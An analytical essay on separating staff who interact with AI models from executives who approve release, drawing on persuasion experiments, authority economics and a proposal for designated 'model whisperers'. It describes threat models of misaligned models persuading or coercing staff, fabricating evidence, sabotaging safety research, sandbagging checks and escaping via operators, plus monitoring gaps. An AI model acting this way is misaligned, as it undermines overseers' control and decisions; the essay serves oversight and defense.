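# Separating the people who talk to an AI model from the people who approve its release

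## The two roles and the reasons for keeping them apart

At companies that build large AI models, some people train each new model, some test it, and a growing number use it for their everyday work before the public hears of it. A much smaller group decides whether to release it. Its members rarely know the model as well as the people below them do, so they depend on what others tell them. Part of governing an AI company is deciding how far to keep the two groups apart, given what the company loses by separating them.

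Model-facing access is permission to exchange messages with a model directly, whether as a tester, a researcher or an employee who wants help with code. Release sign-off is the authority to approve or refuse a model's deployment, inside the company or to the public. A contractor who rates the model's answers has access but no sign-off authority, while a chief executive may well have both.

### One model, from training to release

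Most of the groups in question handled Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Researchers choose the data for such a model and run the training. Crowd workers, whom Anthropic covers in the model's system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a model), are outsiders who are typically paid to write or rate sample answers.

Evaluators start work during training. They run set tasks on successive versions of the model and score the results, often with a script, so an evaluator may never type a word to the model. Red-teamers, whose work is less structured, try to make the model do something forbidden and may spend days in conversation with it. Software now does some of this work too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", AI systems that repeatedly alter a task to find a version in which the model misbehaves.

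Internal users get access next. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a new 24-hour review that took place before staff could widely use the model as an agent that acts through software tools. The review assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. According to an outside summary of the system card (*Section 4a*), a team from several departments ran about twelve assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic opened an early version to staff on 24 February (*Section 1* of the same summary). The most worrying behaviour was discovered only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

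Outside evaluators also test models before release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the evaluators for Mythos 5.2 were the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) and Frontier Design. Such evaluators report their findings but have no vote on the release.

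The upper layers are easiest to see at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a safety review group of company leaders recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview from general release and give it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* reads the company's system card as counting the model as publicly deployed by the announcement of 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as writing that by then it had come to use the model "quite broadly". Whoever made the final decision was therefore working among colleagues who had relied on the model for weeks.

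Release is also no longer the only point that requires sign-off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

### Separated roles and information barriers

Role separation is a rule that no one person may hold two powers that are dangerous together. In an accounts office, for example, the clerk who adds a new supplier to the payment system cannot also approve payments to that supplier. A dishonest clerk who invents a company therefore needs an accomplice to get it paid.

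An information barrier limits what one group in an organisation may learn from, or say to, another. A law firm that acts for two rival bidders puts a separate team on each bid and locks each team out of the other's files. The lawyers on both teams may have the same powers, and the two clerks in the accounts office may talk freely, so a company can limit information without dividing powers, or divide powers without limiting information.

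AI developers already use information barriers, mostly against outsiders. Anthropic cut passages from the public version of its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, but its technical staff could read them. OpenAI's outside assessors cannot access the company's internal Slack messages and must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively with any employee it has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Rules like these protect company secrets but do little for the judgement of the person who approves a release.

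### What a decider may need shielding from

One possible source of pressure is the model itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) lists, among the risks of internal use, an AI agent with its own aims that tries to "gather human supporters via persuasion or coercion". Anthropic built its risk assessment for Mythos Preview around a related threat, a model that uses its position inside an organisation to manipulate that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of safety research, which it could do without persuading anyone.

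The worry that talking to a model could sway the person approving its release has some experimental support. *LLM Wardens* (2026) reports a preregistered study with 120 participants and four decision scenarios, in which a language model with a hidden goal steered people's decisions 65.4% of the time. When a second model watched the conversation and privately warned the user, the figure fell to 30.4%. However, the researchers had set up the first model as an adversary, and the participants were not executives weighing a release over several weeks with colleagues to consult. The result makes it plausible that a model could sway a decider, but it doesn't show how often one would.

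Flattery is a milder version of this problem, and it can happen without the model having a hidden goal. Language models tend to tell people what they like to hear. An executive who has spent a month with an assistant that praises every memo and finishes the dull work on time has reasons to like it that are unrelated to whether it is safe.

The developers are a more familiar problem. They have put months into the model, and many of them own shares whose value depends on products shipping. They also choose which results go at the front of the briefing, so they can tilt a decision without saying anything false. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers can have an incentive to favor approval even when no product is at stake.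 Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that an AI company that deploys a model internally can automate the work of its own researchers, who are its scarcest resource. The team that asks for permission to use the model is then often the team whose work would go faster with it.

Reducing one influence on the decider can increase the other. A decider who never interacts with the model can't be swayed by talking to it, but has to rely on the builders' description of it.

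### Three ways to arrange the powers

The strictest arrangement is a full split, in which no one both talks to the model and approves its release. This applies the accounts-office rule to a model. A tester who has been won over by the model, or has simply grown fond of it, cannot release it, but can still write a glowing report. The protection therefore depends on how much of the model's influence reaches the approvers through the testers. Its charm probably weakens a good deal when passed on this way, but a clever argument or a doctored test result may be just as persuasive secondhand. No frontier developer appears to have published a rule of this kind for the people who approve its releases.

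A company can also filter what the deciders see, to shield them from both the model's persuasion and the developers' lobbying. They might get test scores, incident counts and written answers to set questions, but no transcripts or visits from the product team. However, whoever designs the filter then has a large share of the power, and a standard form leaves no place to report a problem nobody expected. If Anthropic had stopped examining Mythos Preview after its 24-hour review, the deciders would have read that the team found no coherent misaligned goals, but nothing about the behaviour that staff encountered later.

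Even accurately reported scores can mislead, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. This can make the model look worse than it is, as well as better. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company says it combines scores with observations from training and internal use when it decides on deployment. A tight filter on what reaches the approvers would remove many of those observations.

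The loosest arrangement lets deciders use the model as much as they like but requires a second, independent approval, so that one captured decider cannot release a model alone. How well this works depends almost entirely on how independent the two approvers are. Suppose each has a probability *p* of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The probability that both pass it is *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 20%, for illustration, the chance of a double mistake is 4% when the errors are unrelated and 12% when their correlation is 0.5. Two executives who have used the same assistant for the same six weeks, read the same summary and own shares in the same company probably make substantially correlated errors. The second approver may also just defer to the first.

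A company could mix these, for example by letting the chief executive use the model freely and giving the second vote to someone who has never used it and owns no shares.

### Why internal deployment makes this urgent

Internal deployment means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in 2025 that such models may run with weaker safeguards than public ones and that access to them varies from a few executives to the whole company. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI policy post, explains that OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure at this stage, which raises the risk. METR objects to checks that come only before public release because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can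 misuse it, and an agent with bad aims can sabotage research from inside.

The sign-off that most needs protection therefore comes early, when the company knows least about the model. Full separation of the roles gets harder to maintain every week after that, because by then the people who brief the deciders are using the model to write the briefings.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report that Apollo Research issued in November, describe how far this has gone. They divide the delegation of AI research to AI agents into three components:

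- execution, which includes writing research code and generating training data
- review, which means monitoring the agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work
- decision-making, which covers both choosing research directions and authorising go/no-go decisions, the ones whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong.

By their account, nearly all execution is delegated to AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Review is increasingly delegated too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, so people read at most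 one in a million. Go/no-go decisions remain with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers responsible for company safety policies.

The report's executive summary goes further, claiming that companies are "increasingly" handing deployment decisions to agents. The body of the report does not support this. It treats decision-making as the least advanced of the three components and says companies may soon delegate final approvals. Apollo is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, so it has a stake in the closer outside scrutiny it recommends. Most agent activity is presumably routine, and the 50 transcripts were selected from the flagged ones, so the tiny percentage reviewed matters less than how many serious problems both the monitors and the people miss. There is little evidence about that number, and Anthropic itself reported that it "did not run extensive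 evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps.

Barring the executives who approve a release from talking to the new model closes only one route by which AI can influence them. AI agents now write much of the code, help to summarise and analyse the evaluation findings, and screen incidents before a person looks at them. An executive who has never exchanged a message with the new model may still be reading the work of closely related models, which can share its blind spots. The executive keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but real authority, the effective control over what gets decided, may have moved to whoever prepared the options.

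Competition pushes in the same direction. Pistillo and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up only part of a process. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster, so the unchanged part soon limits the overall speed. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait alone would let the sessions finish in about a fifth of the time. An independent approval adds another wait, which takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps speed up.

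An approver in a hurry can rubber-stamp a proposal, signing it without judging it. The report suggests detecting this by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers override. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind, even for the people who review what AI monitors flag.

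## Experiments on how advice from a model shifts judgement

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can persuade an executive to approve its release, but researchers have measured how much models shift the judgement of members of the public and working analysts. Two older works each cover part of a release decision. One, from economics, is about bosses who depend on what their subordinates know, and the other, from marketing, is about managers who can't give up on a product.

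### Persuasion in conversation

The largest of the recent studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tests the most direct form of persuasion, in which a model is instructed to change someone's mind. It reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading models, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people beyond the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

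| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
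| Professional canvassers | 19 | topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of these people had good reasons to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters had picked the topics themselves. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Debaters gained about one point from the tool, which could be chance.

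The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or an AI, asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which the firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, although it still moved people by nearly ten points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader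 was making things up.

This suggests that the length of what the people who approve a release read may matter as much as whether they talk to the model. An executive who exchanges a few short messages with the model may be swayed less than one who never talks to it but reads a long briefing written by AI. The experiments covered only conversations, so extending the result to documents is a guess, though a dense briefing also contains more claims than its reader has time to check.

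The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), but no participants were experts assessing work in their own field. Time reduced the AI's effect much more, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey a median of ten months after the conversation. That is somewhat reassuring for decisions a company will revisit, but a release may go ahead long before the effect wears off.

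Experience with a model may offer better protection. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, a 2025 preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues had people answer quiz questions while a human or a model tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans, who earned money for succeeding. However, its influence declined as the experiment went on, perhaps because people were learning to discount its advice. If such learning carries over to workplace decisions, an executive who has used the model daily for months would be harder to sway than one who first uses it just before the decision. Banning the deciders from all contact with the model would then deprive them of this protection.

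The evidence for this is thin. A short quiz has right answers, and participants have no time to grow fond of an assistant. The type of persuasion may matter too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a later version of the quiz study attributed part of the model's advantage to emphatic wording, which played no such role in their own experiments. People may find it easier to see through emphasis than through many plausible facts. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations fade or accumulate.

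### An agent's preference in expert work

Deciders and their staff usually get a model's advice as suggestions while it helps them with their work, rather than in conversations meant to persuade them. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this kind of advice on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Anthropic, which ran the trial on its own product, summarises it in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

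Each participant analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative to find out whether an advisory programme had helped its farms, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The work took about an hour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) identifies the assistant as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure output by crop yield per hectare or by yield per operating cost. They could compare farms by their adjusted levels of output or by how much that output had changed over time. They also had to decide which farms to cover and how to weight the data. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a separate coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour.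 The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

The trial compared analysts whose agents favoured one option with analysts whose agents favoured the other. The coin flip made the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the comparison isolates the effect of the agents' preference. Because no group had a neutral agent, the trial can't show what the analysts would have chosen with one. Another eleven analysts worked without an agent, but they are a poor control group because they had chosen to work that way.

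On the four choices of method, participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since they would have matched a random preference half the time. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the effect of the preference is 72 percentage points. If nobody opposed the agent out of contrariness, its preference determined about 72% of the choices. In another 14%, participants would have agreed regardless, and in the last 14% they chose the other option. OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives rates between 81% and 92% for the four choices, so no single odd question produced the result.

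Some analysts had already taken a side before hearing the agent's case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Analysts may have followed the agent because both options were reasonable and they saw little point in arguing, but that explanation fits less well for those who had already taken a side.

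The final recommendation moved less. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In a group of 50, that is a difference of four or five people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a one-sided p-value of 0.069 for the main analysis, above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and 0.037 without adjustment for the participants' characteristics. By this stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's benefit and a threshold of 3–4% improvement to compare it with, so the recommendation was less open to argument.

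But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agents' assigned preferences on those choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or ending the programme. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The agents had limited success in arguing directly for a verdict, but they had already helped choose the measurements it was based on.

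Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% figure in discussing go/no-go decisions, as a reason to doubt that formal human authorisation guarantees a human decision. But the figure describes choices of method. The direct effect on the recommendation, which is the part of the task closest to an authorisation, was about 17 points and uncertain. A version of their concern still holds, because an AI adviser can influence a decision through the analysis, and an approver who reads only the final proposal is unlikely to notice.

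The analysts interpreted ambiguous data and wrote a recommendation for someone else to act on, so their job was closer to a safety evaluator's than to an executive's. An evaluator at an AI company would make equivalent choices about which tests to count, which versions of the model to include, and whether to report its average behaviour or its worst. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about the people who brief those who approve a release.

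In other respects the task differed greatly from a release decision. Each analyst worked alone on invented data, with no colleague to object and no product waiting. Both options were always defensible, while releasing a model can be plainly wrong. The researchers also gave the agents strong preferences so that they could measure the effect. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* lists this among the limitations Anthropic acknowledges, along with the use of a single task. But the agents were honest, and a model willing to distort the data might have had more influence.

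According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late weakens a safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results, which hardly matters for an effect of 72 points but might matter for an effect of 17 points.

Taking an agent's advice can also be sensible. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one, and those with an agent finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. The agent doesn't account for the whole difference, because the analysts without one had less experience. TecnoAndroid points out that a reviewer who adopts a sound argument has not given up thinking. A company should worry when people follow advice whether or not it is good.

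In another study that TecnoAndroid describes, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments on bad advice with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. They chose that option far less often when an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. "We don't know yet" is one of the most useful answers a release committee can give, so a tool that makes people reluctant to say it could do a lot of harm, even if it never recommends release.

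### Approving what one cannot check

An executive who accepts 98 proposals out of 100 may be careless or may have an excellent team, so a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) why even a conscientious boss will often approve whatever subordinates propose.

In their model a decider has the formal authority to choose among several projects, and an adviser can propose one. Each of them may or may not find out what the projects are worth. The decider succeeds with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*. Some projects are disastrous, so a person who knows nothing about them does better to choose none than to pick at random. A decider who is informed takes the project she likes best. If only the adviser is informed, she accepts the adviser's proposal, provided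 their interests overlap enough to make that better than doing nothing. The adviser's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

If the decider is informed one time in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the adviser nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), the adviser's proposal determines the decision with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81. The next table keeps *e* at 0.9 and raises *E*.

| *E* | Adviser's proposal settles it | Decider's own knowledge settles it | Neither is informed |
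|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The decider has the same formal authority in every row. Her real authority exceeds the adviser's only when *E* reaches about 0.47. A rule that keeps her away from the model tends to lower *E*, unless the company gives her some other way to learn about the model.

Her loss depends on how often the adviser's preferences differ from hers. With *E* = 0.1, if the adviser's favourite project differs from hers one time in ten, about 8% of decisions go in a direction she would not have chosen. If it differs half the time, about 40% do. A safety team that shares her caution can therefore safely hold a lot of real authority, while a product team with a launch date to meet is a riskier adviser.

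Learning more also has a drawback. In the model, advisers put more effort into finding things out when their proposals are likely to count, so a decider who investigates everything herself discourages them. Suppose that raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.5 causes *e* to drop from 0.9 to 0.6. The decider knows far more than she did, but the chance that neither of them is informed rises from 9% to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. An executive who insists on testing every model personally could have this effect on a testing team.

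The model assumes that an informed decider never changes their mind in response to advice. Anthropic's analysts had the data in front of them, yet those who had already taken a side abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. The formula leaves out this influence, so 0.81 may be too low for an adviser as persuasive as a modern language model.

One way to estimate *E* is to plant flawed proposals among the real ones, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. A decider who is informed one time in ten should catch about one flaw in ten, however many sound proposals she has approved. Similarly, American clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratories don't. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

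The test matters more as the volume of work grows. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An approver who doesn't fully understand a change can still refuse it, but has little basis for doing so.

### Attachment to one's own project

A person who knows everything about a project can still judge it badly because she started it. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin asked managers to decide whether to continue with a failing new product. Managers tended to stay committed to the product, and better information did little to change that. Bringing in a new decision maker when the question of stopping arose reduced the commitment, as did setting a rule in advance for when to stop.

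This is some of the best support for separating roles at an AI company, but not for separating them by who talks to the model. The new decision maker helped because they had not launched the product. A chief executive who approved the budget for a training run and announced the model to investors may be attached to it without ever having sent it a message, while a security engineer from another department who has used it every day for a month may have no stake in its release. A rule based only on contact with the model would let the chief executive vote and exclude the engineer.

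The comparison has limits. Sales figures show when a product is failing, but a dangerous model may have excellent test results. Stopping something already on sale is also a different decision from approving it for the first time. A newcomer would probably be less attached to a model, but would start with a low *E* and have to rely on the people who built the model.

A stopping rule can fail if the people applying it are influenced in how they measure the result. The farming analysts in effect had such a rule, since the programme had to reach a set improvement, but the agents still influenced the recommendation through the choices that produced the estimate. A company that sets a limit on dangerous behaviour before testing begins should therefore also decide in advance how it will measure that behaviour.

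### Committees and written reasons

Several people usually share a release decision and record it in writing, while the participants in these experiments decided alone. Companies often require written reasons to guard against careless approval, but the results of the analysts' trial are discouraging. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most could accurately recall what they had decided, so their records would have been reliable about the choices but misleading about where the reasons came from.

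In the survey afterwards, 52% of participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it the leading role. They may not have realised this, so asking approvers to declare whether an AI swayed them would achieve little. It would be more useful to have approvers write down their view before they see the model's, and to keep both. They could still switch, but a later reader could see that they had.

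Adding people helps less if they all use the same model. Suppose three analysts work separately, each follows their agent's preference 86% of the time, and they then vote. If all three agents favour the same option, the majority will choose it about 95% of the time, so voting strengthens the bias. The analysts will also be unanimous 64% of the time. If a separate coin flip had set each agent's preference, they would be unanimous only 25% of the time, and the company could tell from their disagreement that the question was still open. OBOZ.UA reports a similar concern from the researchers, that teams using models with the same preferences could reach conclusions that only look independent.

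These figures assume that the analysts never talk to each other. Members of real committees do, and one who asks why the team measured yield per hectare might quickly undo the agent's influence. She might also say nothing because everyone else agrees. A trial could test this by giving some committees agents that share a preference and others agents with different preferences, then letting the members argue before they vote.

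## A proposal that only a few designated staff talk to new models

Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial never noticed that an agent was steering them. If people can't tell when a model is influencing them, a company could at least limit how many people talk to it and what those people can do afterwards. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* sketches rules for this. A writer who uses the name niplav posted it in July 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It mainly recommends that AI developers appoint "model whisperers", who would be the only staff to talk to a newly trained model and would have no other relevant access to the company's systems.

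The post is about superpersuasion, meaning persuasion better than any human's. A model trying to copy itself off the company's servers could breach the security or persuade an operator to help. Companies already work hard on security, partly because the same defences keep foreign governments from stealing the model. Niplav admits that companies' neglect of persuasion is mostly justified, since they train their models to write software and not to persuade.

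The proposal is one person's sketch, and it drew little notice. GreaterWrong (2025), an alternative site for reading the forum, dates it to 23 July and shows 21 points and one comment. *AI Persuasion*, a forum index page by Dakara and plex, credits it to niplav and Claude. According to niplav, Claude helped with ideas and criticism but wrote none of the text. The index also lists forum members' reports of the AI-box experiment, an older role-play in which one gatekeeper both talks to an AI and can release it.

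### The rules for designated staff

Whisperers are the first people to talk to a model, during its training or just after. Everyone else may use the model only after the company has finished checking it for superpersuasion, and only if nobody has modified it since the last check. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about a later one. The post doesn't describe the checks or name who runs them.

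Whisperers can't write code for the company's systems or change anyone's access permissions, so a whisperer won over by a model can't do much for it. The company removes a whisperer from the job within 24 hours for trying to access infrastructure or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get around the limits on contact, or bring colleagues or outsiders into conversation with the model. A whisperer the model has won over might well do these things, so an attempt is also a warning about the model. A manager must hear about the attempt within eight hours, but the post gives no instructions for what the manager should do about the model.

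Before hiring whisperers, the company screens them for low neuroticism and a personal and family history of good psychological health. It may also prefer people with an unusual background or little online presence, because they are harder for a model to identify. The company screens them again about every three months for psychological health and commitment to its mission, since screening before hiring can't detect changes caused by the job.

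Some of these criteria would cause problems. American law generally bars employers from asking about family medical history. Testing for commitment to the mission could also backfire, because a whisperer who comes to believe the company should not release its model may seem to the screener to be losing that commitment.

Whisperers work in pairs, and the two should differ greatly in background, gender and ethnicity, so that an approach that works on one is less likely to work on the other. They may not talk to each other directly. One exchanges messages with the model, while the other reads and approves each reply before the first sees it. This protects the person typing more than the person approving, who reads everything unfiltered.

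*Methods of defense against AGI manipulation* (MarkelKori, 2025), an earlier post that niplav builds on, proposes a different use of pairs. Two operators work on the same question and record their findings separately, and a serious discrepancy leads to a further check. This version gives the company a record of disagreement, and a company could use both versions.

Finally, whisperers may not transfer to any other job in the company, especially one that works with model weights or sets the company's long-term direction. Without this rule, a model could cultivate a junior tester who joins the release committee a few years later. MarkelKori, by contrast, wants to rotate all operators, reviewers and auditors every two or three months to keep their attention fresh. A company that replaced a team of eight every three months would expose 32 people to the model in a year, and many of them would presumably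 move to other jobs in the company. Niplav's rule would keep the number at eight but leave them in a job without prospects.

The transfer rule prevents a whisperer from becoming an executive, but an executive can still use the model after the checks are over and then vote on its release.

### Headings from a federal security catalogue

Niplav arranged the rules under the nine personnel-security headings in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, a page from the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, reprints the text. Much of the text leaves details for each organisation to set, such as how soon a departing employee must lose access.

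| Heading | What NIST asks for | What niplav puts there |
|---|---|---|
| PS-1 Policy and procedures | A written policy for specified staff or roles | Whisperers meet each model first |
| PS-2 Position risk designation | A risk rating for every post | Nothing |
| PS-3 Screening | Screening before access, and again when the organisation's conditions require it | Psychological screening, repeated about every three months |
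| PS-4 Termination | An end to access, and an exit interview on security topics | An end to access within 24 hours, and an exit interview on attitudes to AI and loyalty to humanity |
| PS-5 Transfer | A review of access when someone changes jobs | No transfers |
| PS-6 Access agreements | Signed agreements, reviewed at set intervals | Limited contact with models, reviewed every three months |
| PS-7 External personnel | Security rules for outside providers | No outsiders as whisperers |
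| PS-8 Sanctions | A formal process, with notice to specified staff | Removal within 24 hours, with notice to a manager within eight |
| PS-9 Position descriptions | Security duties in job descriptions | Nothing |

NIST wrote its rules to protect computer systems from unreliable people. niplav wants to protect people from an unreliable system, so the biggest change is to the rules on transfers. An ordinary employee can move to a new job safely enough once the company has adjusted their access. A whisperer may still be influenced by the model after moving, and changing their access doesn't remove that influence.

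Leaving PS-2 blank matters because a company that rated the risk of every position would have to consider what happens if a model wins over its chief executive or a member of its release committee. The proposal sets detailed rules for the people who talk to the model but doesn't cover who approves its release. A company that wanted to separate the two groups fully could add a rule under PS-2 barring anyone who will vote on a model from using it before the vote.

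### Whether persuasion spreads to colleagues

The proposal assumes that persuasion is gradual, so no ten-word message can win a reader over. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this, since a single conversation with an AI shifted people's opinions but fell far short of converting them.

Another assumption is that neither people nor automated systems can easily detect persuasion. Niplav gives this only a 45% chance of being true and says that many more protections become possible if it is false. The warnings in *LLM Wardens* cut successful steering by more than half, so a second model can evidently detect some persuasion.

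This assumption is also hard to reconcile with the rule that lets other staff talk to the model after the checks. If nobody can easily detect persuasion, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is safe to talk to. The checks might instead measure how far the model can shift volunteers' opinions when told to try, although a model with hidden aims could deliberately underperform. Niplav acknowledges that even the protections are hard to test, because no superpersuader is available and the best human persuaders are too expensive. Niplav suggests training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for a person, but expects this to mostly produce strange inputs that confuse the weaker model.

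The most important assumption for a release decision is what niplav calls "non-infection", which means that if a model persuades Alice, she can't then persuade Bob by a similar method unless she already had that ability. The barrier depends on this because people who don't talk to the model must still listen to the whisperers, who do. If persuasion passed easily from person to person, the barrier would only delay it. Niplav allows one exception, for information that Alice would feel compelled to share with as many people as possible.

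The assumption is plausible if taken literally. Alice doesn't gain the model's speed or its supply of facts by talking to it. She will retell its argument from memory and in fewer words, and much of the AI's advantage in Hackenburg's experiments came from the volume of text.

But Alice may not need the model's skill to persuade Bob. The company hired her to know the model, and Bob can't check what she tells him. If she says she has spent three weeks with it and trusts it, he has good reason to believe her. She may also be repeating the model's arguments. Most analysts in the farming trial repeated the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent, so anyone reading their reasons would have seen the agent's arguments presented as a colleague's. The trial didn't test whether such readers were convinced.

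*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that an AI seeking power could work through a "portfolio of human proxies". A commenter on the post imagines a model that is likeable but not necessarily clever. Several talented people become attached to it and use their own skills on its behalf, for instance to win over a politician who normally avoids computers. A release committee that has never used the model could be won over in much the same way.

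A model can also influence people through someone who has no attachment to it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a fictional leader whose AI turns her against a longtime adviser over the course of a month. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report showing that his advice was usually wrong, and when she asks for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest it can find. This leader talks to the AI herself, but the chief of staff's part takes only a passing remark and no special talent.

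Alice's colleagues know she gets enthusiastic about things, and they can partly correct for it by questioning her or comparing her account with the test scores. Managers also learn to discount what they hear from specialists who exaggerate the importance of their own field. Such corrections are harder when everyone who has met the model belongs to the same small team.

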